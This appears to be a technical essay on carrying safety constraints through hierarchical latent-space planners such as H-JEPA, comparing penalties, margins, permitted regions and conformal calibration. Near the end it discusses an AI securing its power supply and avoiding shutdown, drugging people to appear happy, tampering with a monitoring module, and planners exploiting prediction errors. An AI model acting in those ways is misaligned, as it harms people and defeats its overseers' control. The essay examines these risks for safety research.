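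$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} + \mu\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(v^{(\ell)}(z^{(\ell)}_t, a^{(\ell)}_t),\; y_t\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if a violation occurs during the step, BCE is binary cross-entropy (the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions), and $\mu$ is a weight. Since the levels are trained together, this term would also push the lower encoders to keep the relevant information. But the designer would have to know the constraint before training, whereas H-JEPA can take a new goal image at any time. The term could also undo part of the benefit of abstraction. If the level-2 state includes the ankle angle again, the goal and subgoal costs will depend on it again, and the planner may again choose a plan that ends in the wrong place with the right pose.

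A separate safety encoder would leave those costs unchanged. In the single-level comparison, however, this encoder only had to evaluate the next action from a real image. An upper planner must also evaluate its second and later macro-actions, which start from states for which there is no camera image, so the safety encoder would need its own predictor at every level that checks the constraint.

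## Passing constraints from one level to the next

A subgoal specifies where the lower level should arrive, but not what it should avoid on the way. Suppose the upper planner in FourRoom chooses a route around a forbidden area, with one predicted state before a corner of the area and the next after it. Level 1 receives only the second state as its subgoal. The shortest path to that state cuts across the corner, and its subgoal cost is zero because it ends at the subgoal. The planning costs of Zhang and colleagues contain only distances to the goal and to subgoals, so they do not penalize entering the forbidden area.

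A designer could carry the constraint down in four ways:

| Design | What the upper level does | What the level below does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated constraint | Discards plans whose predicted states violate it | Discards its own violating plans |
| Penalty | Adds a cost for each predicted violation | Adds a cost of the same kind |
| Safety margin | Keeps planned states well away from the forbidden area | Follows the subgoals closely |
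| Permitted region | Sends a region along with each subgoal | Stays inside the region on the way |

### Repeating the constraint

Only level 1 produces real actions, so a correct check at that level prevents violations no matter how poor the upper plan is, as long as some permitted action always remains. The upper check helps the planner avoid routes that level 1 will later block. Without it, the agent may get stuck at the edge of the forbidden area, as it did at the wall in the earlier example. If the upper check is too strict, the planner rejects routes the agent could have used safely.

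Level 1 has to check more than whether the next state is permitted. A car moving at full speed just in front of a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. JEPA-Shield, the parking planner of Kim and colleagues, therefore uses a stop of up to 1.2 seconds as a backup manoeuvre. Before it accepts the first few action blocks of a plan, it appends the stop and checks the whole sequence. It then extends the accepted part one block at a time. When a check fails, it keeps the last version that passed, including the stop.

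This works only if a valid stop exists at the start and stopping is safe. A car can brake and wait, but a drone can't switch off its motors in flight. H-JEPA's level 1 plans only two steps ahead when it follows a subgoal, so it would also need a longer horizon for any robot that takes more than two steps to reach safety.

Planners that sample many candidates often average the best ones, but the average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one candidate passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes straight into it. JEPA-Shield therefore checks the averaged plan again before the vehicle moves. An upper planner that averages macro-actions would need the same final check.

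### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty is easier to add to the existing planners, because they already minimise a cost:

$$C = C_{\text{sub}} + w\,V$$

Here $V$ is the amount of violation and $w$ is its weight. Suppose the agent stands at the edge of a forbidden strip one unit wide, and its subgoal is two units ahead, on the other side. No path around the strip fits within the planner's horizon.

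| Plan | Squared distance to the subgoal | Violation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the edge | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cross the strip | 0 | 1 | $w$ |

The agent waits only if $w$ is greater than 4. With a weight of 3, it crosses.

The required weight depends on where the upper level puts the subgoal and on the shape of the forbidden area. If the subgoal is three units ahead, crossing removes a squared distance of 9, so the weight must exceed 9. If the strip is a tenth of a unit wide and the subgoal is again two units ahead, crossing adds a violation of 0.1, so the weight must exceed 40.

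A fixed penalty for any violation, however short, would handle narrow strips, but it gives H-JEPA's planner no gradient to follow in its search. Squaring the violation makes the cost smooth but barely penalizes small violations. With a weight of 9, the best plan in the example puts the agent 0.2 units inside the strip, because this lowers the squared distance from 4 to 3.24 and adds a penalty of only 0.36.

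Distances also have different scales at different levels of H-JEPA. If the two-unit movement has a length of 2 in the level-1 space and 6 in the level-2 space, the weight must exceed 4 at level 1 and 36 at level 2. Training can change both scales, so a weight large enough for one model may be too small for the next.

A very large weight on violations may make the planner too sensitive to estimation errors. On AntMaze, where two unrelated states may be about 768 apart in squared distance, a weight of 5,000 would outweigh almost any gain from a one-unit violation. But a false estimate of 0.01 units would then add 50 to the cost of a harmless plan, which may be enough to make the planner avoid a good route.

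A penalty on predicted violations can't prevent a violation that the model fails to predict, however large its weight. In parking experiments by Kim and colleagues, the planner with a large penalty for predicted collisions was often unsafe and parked successfully in only 29.2% of trials with a car and 35.4% with a tractor and trailer.

### How much space a margin takes

With a safety margin, the upper level can allow for what happens between its predictions. Let $D$ be the furthest the agent can travel during one upper step, and let $e$ be the largest gap between a planned position and the agent's real position at that moment. The agent can't enter the forbidden area if every planned position is further away from it than

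$$m = \frac{D}{2} + e$$

The path between two coarse states is at most $D$ long, so every point on it is within $D/2$ of one of its ends. Each end is within $e$ of a planned position, so every point on the path is within $D/2 + e$ of a planned position.

In FourRoom, $D$ is 50 pixels at level 3. With perfect tracking, the margin is 25 pixels on each side, so the planner can't place a state in any passage narrower than 50 pixels. It can't skip over the passage either, because a state 25 pixels in front of a wall and another 25 pixels behind it are more than 50 pixels apart if the wall has any thickness.

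| Level | Farthest travel per step (pixels) | Narrowest usable passage, $e = 0$ | Narrowest usable passage, $e = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The margin is wide because it allows for the agent wandering to the side and coming back. If two planned positions are nearly $D$ apart, the agent doesn't have time to wander that far. With perfect tracking, its path must stay inside an ellipse with the two positions as its foci. For positions 40 pixels apart and $D = 50$, the ellipse extends only $\sqrt{25^2 - 20^2} = 15$ pixels to each side. A planner that checked the ellipse could use a straight passage 30 pixels wide.

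Both versions need distances in pixels or metres, but the same latent distance may correspond to ten pixels in one room and sixty in another. The planner could use a small network to read the position from each upper state, but then $e$ has to include the network's error. A low subgoal cost doesn't guarantee a small $e$, because the cost measures how well level 1 matches the subgoal in latent space.

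### Hierarchical control with known dynamics

Control engineers have used margins in two-level systems with mathematical guarantees. In *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems*, Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) connect the levels with what they call a contract. The lower controller is guaranteed to keep the vehicle within a fixed error set around the planned path. The planner enlarges every obstacle by this set and plans around the enlarged obstacles.

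In their simulation of a quadcopter, the planner works in steps of 0.5 seconds and the controller in steps of 0.05 seconds. The planner also checks the nine points between two of its own steps, which it can calculate because the dynamics are known. At 1.5 metres per second along one axis, the quadcopter travels 75 centimetres between planner steps but only 7.5 centimetres between checked points. Checking these points reduces the $D/2$ part of the margin from 37.5 to 3.75 centimetres. (The published guarantee applies to the checked points, so even this small gap remains.)

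The contract can have several modes. In the example, a slow mode limits the speed along each horizontal axis to 1 metre per second and has a small error set. A fast mode allows 1.5 metres per second but needs more room. The planner chooses the mode and the path together, so it can slow down for a narrow passage instead of avoiding it.

Kögel and colleagues prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too, and that the vehicle never violates its constraints. The planner can always reuse the rest of its old plan and add a final movement that keeps the vehicle in a safe set, for example by hovering. The proof needs three main assumptions:

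- The vehicle follows known linear equations, plus a disturbance.
- The disturbance never exceeds a known bound.
- The planner knows the shape and position of every obstacle.

The guarantee covers safety but not reaching the goal. In one simulation with a single mode, the planner looked 15 steps ahead and found no way around an obstacle. With 30 steps it found one, but each plan took up to 60 seconds to compute and a new one was due every half second. With two modes, the quadcopter reached the goal directly.

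In their work on approximate simulation, Antoine Girard and George Pappas studied when a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. Their method needs two functions. An interface turns each command for the simple model into a command for the detailed one, and a simulation function gives an upper bound on how far apart the two models can get.

Suppose the simple model is a point moving along a planned path, and the interface makes a drone fly towards the point at 2 metres per second for each metre of distance. If the point moves at 0.5 metres per second, the drone falls behind until the gap is 0.25 metres, when it flies as fast as the point. If the point moves at 1 metre per second, the gap grows to 0.5 metres. A planner that keeps the point more than 0.5 metres from every obstacle then also keeps the drone safe.

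An exact version of this relation tolerates no error, as *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) notes, so it fits far fewer pairs of models. The conditions for an approximate relation are well understood for linear systems, but *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) calls finding the two functions for arbitrary systems a difficult and open problem.

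Later work relaxes the conditions. Schweidel and Yin (2022), in *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis*, let the error depend on the planner's commands as well as its states, which allows simpler planning models. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) also includes the simple model's commands in the relation and shows that some pairs of systems meet only the new condition. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) learns the tracking controller and certifies a bound on its error, but still starts from two defined models of the robot.

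H-JEPA meets few of these conditions. Kögel and colleagues calculate the planner's model from the detailed one, so both predict the same position for an undisturbed vehicle after ten small steps. H-JEPA trains a separate predictor for each level, so its levels can disagree, as in the wall example. Nobody can determine the largest error of such a predictor over all possible inputs. Tests can only measure how often the error exceeds a given size on the inputs tested. The guarantees also depend on a controller that always keeps the error within its bound, but level 1 uses a search that may return a poor plan.

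### Handing down a permitted region

The lower controller of Kögel and colleagues never receives the obstacles. It receives a path and the set of permitted deviations from it, which makes its problem much easier to solve. A hierarchical joint-embedding planner could do something similar by sending a radius $r$ with each subgoal. The lower level would then have to satisfy this condition at every predicted step $i$:

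$$\big\|E^{(2)}(\hat z^{(1)}_i) - \hat z^{(2),*}\big\|_2 \le r$$

This region is crude because it must include the agent's current state, so $r$ can't be smaller than the distance from that state to the subgoal. If the subgoal is two units ahead, the region also reaches at least two units to each side and may contain the corner that the agent should avoid. A narrow tube along the line between the two states would fit better on a floor plan, but in latent space that line may pass through unrealistic states.

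The upper level could also send a choice of rule instead of a shape, by selecting one of several trained classifiers, such as "stay in this corridor", for the lower level to apply at every step. This would be close to Meta AI's description of upper-level actions as constraints on the sequence of lower-level states. The upper level could also use information that the lower level lacks, for example that another robot will need the neighbouring corridor in a minute.

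A region in the upper space can't restrict the ant's ankle angle, so level 1 would still have to check a limit on it. The region also has to contain a path that the lower level can follow. Kögel and colleagues prove that it does for their system, but a latent planner would have to test this by running the lower level.

### Margins measured from errors

Two recent planners use conformal prediction to replace the known error bound with a measured one. This statistical method sets a margin from the model's errors on data it wasn't trained on. Both planners work on a single level, so they don't show whether a constraint still holds when passed from one level to the next.

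JEPA-Shield first uses a small network to translate LeWM's predicted latent states into physical movement. It then sets its margins as follows:

1. Predict the movement in 1,000 held-out recordings and compare it with what really happened.
2. Divide each error by the largest training error for the same coordinate and prediction time.
3. Keep only the largest of these ratios for each recording.
4. Sort the 1,000 ratios and take the 951st, which gives a coverage of 95%.
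5. Multiply this ratio by the largest training errors to get a margin for each coordinate and time.

If the ratio is 0.8 and the largest training error after three seconds was 0.5 metres, the margin at three seconds is 0.4 metres. Because each recording contributes its worst error, one margin covers the whole predicted movement.

Removing parts of the planner shows what each contributes (success in %):

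| Task | No shield | Shield without margin | Shield with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 75.0 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| Tractor and trailer | 60.4 | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 84.4 | 97.9 | 99.0 |

Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer episodes were unsafe. With the shield but no margin, violations still occurred in the first two tasks. The margin raises success here, partly because an episode with a violation can't count as a success, but in FourRoom it would close narrow passages.

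The full planner's 288 trials without a violation are strong evidence, but they are still compatible with a true violation rate of 1%. The 95% guarantee assumes that the plan resembles the calibration data, which came from recorded actions and not from a planner's search. The margin covers errors in predicted movement, but not obstacles that the system fails to recognise in the image.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the constraint in latent space. Its planner, SLS², uses a LeWM-style model and a classifier that gives each latent state a safety score. The researchers trained the classifier on images they had labelled with the simulator's rule. The planner calculates how far prediction errors could push the latent state from its planned path, and how much this could lower the score.

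Suppose a planned state has a score of 1.5 and the calibrated minimum is 0.4. If the latent state could be off by 0.2 in a direction where the score changes by 5 per unit, the real score could be as low as 0.5, and the planner accepts the state. It would reject a state with a planned score of 1.3, because the real score could be as low as 0.3. The margin is in units of the classifier's score, so the planner doesn't need distances in metres. But the margin is only as reliable as the classifier, and someone has to be able to label images as safe or unsafe.

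Nath and colleagues tested three constraints. A two-joint arm called Reacher had to keep one joint within a range of angles, a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while carrying a cube, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. These are the shares of trials without a violation:

| Task | No constraint | Constraint without error margin | SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0% | 100% | 100% |
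| Cube | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Rope | 54% | 69% | 100% |

The middle column also includes a condition that keeps the plan close to familiar latent states. On Cube, the planner violated the constraint in more than two thirds of the trials even though the constraint was correct, so the margin for prediction errors accounted for most of the difference. With 35 trials, the true rate for SLS² on Cube could be between about 81% and 98%. On the rope task, the margin reduced success, since SLS² reached the goal in 89% of trials and the unconstrained planner reached it in all of them.

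The guarantee for SLS² assumes that errors during planning are like those in the calibration data. To make this more likely, the researchers collected calibration data from runs with varied starts and goals. They divided the permitted failure probability among the steps. If the total is 10% over ten steps, each step is allowed a 1% chance of failure, which requires at least 99 calibration examples.

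A hierarchical version could use the same statistics to find $e$. Running the whole hierarchy many times and recording the largest gap in each run between the planned and the real position would be better than calibrating each predictor separately. Separate calibration would miss the errors that arise when level 1 fails to follow the upper plan, while the recorded gap includes wrong upper predictions, failed searches and slipping feet. The measurement would hold only for that version of the planner, because wider margins lead to different routes, on which the errors may be larger or smaller.

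### LeCun's guardrail objectives

LeCun's 2022 paper left open where the intrinsic cost belongs in a hierarchy. He gave a clearer answer in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), his slides for a talk at MIT. There he divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, unchangeable terms meant to ensure safety. The task objective applies to the final state and the guardrails to every state on the way. For hierarchical planning, he writes that "guardrail objectives ensure safety at every level".

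The slides use a trip from New York University to Paris as an example. The upper level minimises the distance to Paris, and its predicted state, being at the airport, becomes the objective of the level below. In the 2022 diagram, the upper level passed down its abstract actions instead. The version in the slides is closer to H-JEPA, with guardrails added.

LeCun argues that such systems are controllable because they can act only by minimising their objectives. He compares writing objectives to making laws and expects researchers to solve the alignment problem through trial and error in isolated test systems. Guardrails depend on learning the cost modules and preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain, both of which he lists among the unsolved problems.

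AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had already criticised the 2022 version of the idea in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but objects that nobody knows what to write into the intrinsic cost to achieve this.

Byrnes argues that some of LeCun's suggested cost terms could even make a system harder to control. A capable system that minimises the risk of an empty battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing that term wouldn't be enough, because many other goals also give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

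Byrnes tries to fill in the missing details for the cost terms that should make the system care about people. People could label video frames by whether someone nearby is happy or in pain, and a network trained on these labels could become a fixed part of the cost. He thinks this could fail in two ways, since the network may misjudge situations unlike its training examples and the critic may misjudge plans unlike anything the system has experienced. Planning makes both errors more likely to matter because the search looks for whatever gets a low cost. For example, a system might keep people drugged so that they appear happy and praise it.

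H-JEPA's search on Push-T already benefits from prediction errors in this way, though that doesn't show that a more capable system would seek power.

In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that the intrinsic cost would take latent states, not images, as input. Byrnes replied that this might reduce one of the two problems but would make labelling harder, since people can't easily tell what a latent state represents. He also asked how an unchangeable cost could work when the latent states change as the world model learns. Another commenter suggested updating the world model slowly enough for the other parts and the people supervising them to keep up.

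A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), uses the name H-JEPA for LeCun's whole proposal. It suggests adding a module to record how much each kind of cost usually contributes at each planning level. For example, saving power might normally dominate when the robot plans a single movement, while people's wellbeing should dominate when it plans a day. If self-interested costs had an unusually large influence on the day's plan, the module would trigger replanning or a change of settings. The reply says this gives no guarantee, because the module could fail or the robot could tamper with it. Byrnes answered that he couldn't see how to turn the text into code.

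The experiments with JEPA-Shield and SLS² test whether a planner can enforce a rule that people already know how to state. They don't address Byrnes's broader question of how to write a rule for human wellbeing. They do support LeCun's view that a designer can add a constraint to a trained world model without retraining it. But LeCun's guardrails are costs that the planner minimises together with the task cost, and the parking planner that worked this way was often unsafe. The reliable systems reject unsafe plans outright and leave a margin for error.

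### Guardrails when several levels plan

In a hierarchy, each guardrail belongs at a level whose states contain the information needed to check it. In a plan for a trip to Paris, a rule against stepping into traffic belongs at a low level, because a state predicted an hour ahead doesn't include the cars on the street. A rule against travelling without a valid passport belongs at a higher level, because no single movement towards the airport breaks it. Safety at every level therefore requires different guardrails at different levels.

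The lower guardrails must also take priority over the subgoal. If the planner adds the two costs, a distant subgoal can outweigh a guardrail, as in the strip example. The upper level could then weaken the effect of a level 1 guardrail without changing the guardrail itself. If the subgoal cost were capped at 10, any guardrail weight above 10 would be enough to prevent a violation of one unit, but the planner would lose guidance when the subgoal is far away. Discarding unsafe plans before comparing the rest avoids the problem, provided level 1 always has a safe fallback and the upper level receives a signal that its subgoal was blocked.

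A fixed guardrail function can still fail if the encoder changes. A function that measures heat from a level-2 state may measure something else after the level-1 or level-2 encoder is retrained. The designer would have to freeze every encoder below the guardrail, or test and recalibrate the guardrail after each update.

Byrnes's concern about searches that exploit errors applies to each level separately. If an upper guardrail wrongly accepts a route past a hot stove, a level-1 guardrail can still stop the gripper before it burns. But the lower guardrails can't catch a harmful plan that the upper guardrail wrongly accepts if each movement in the plan is harmless.
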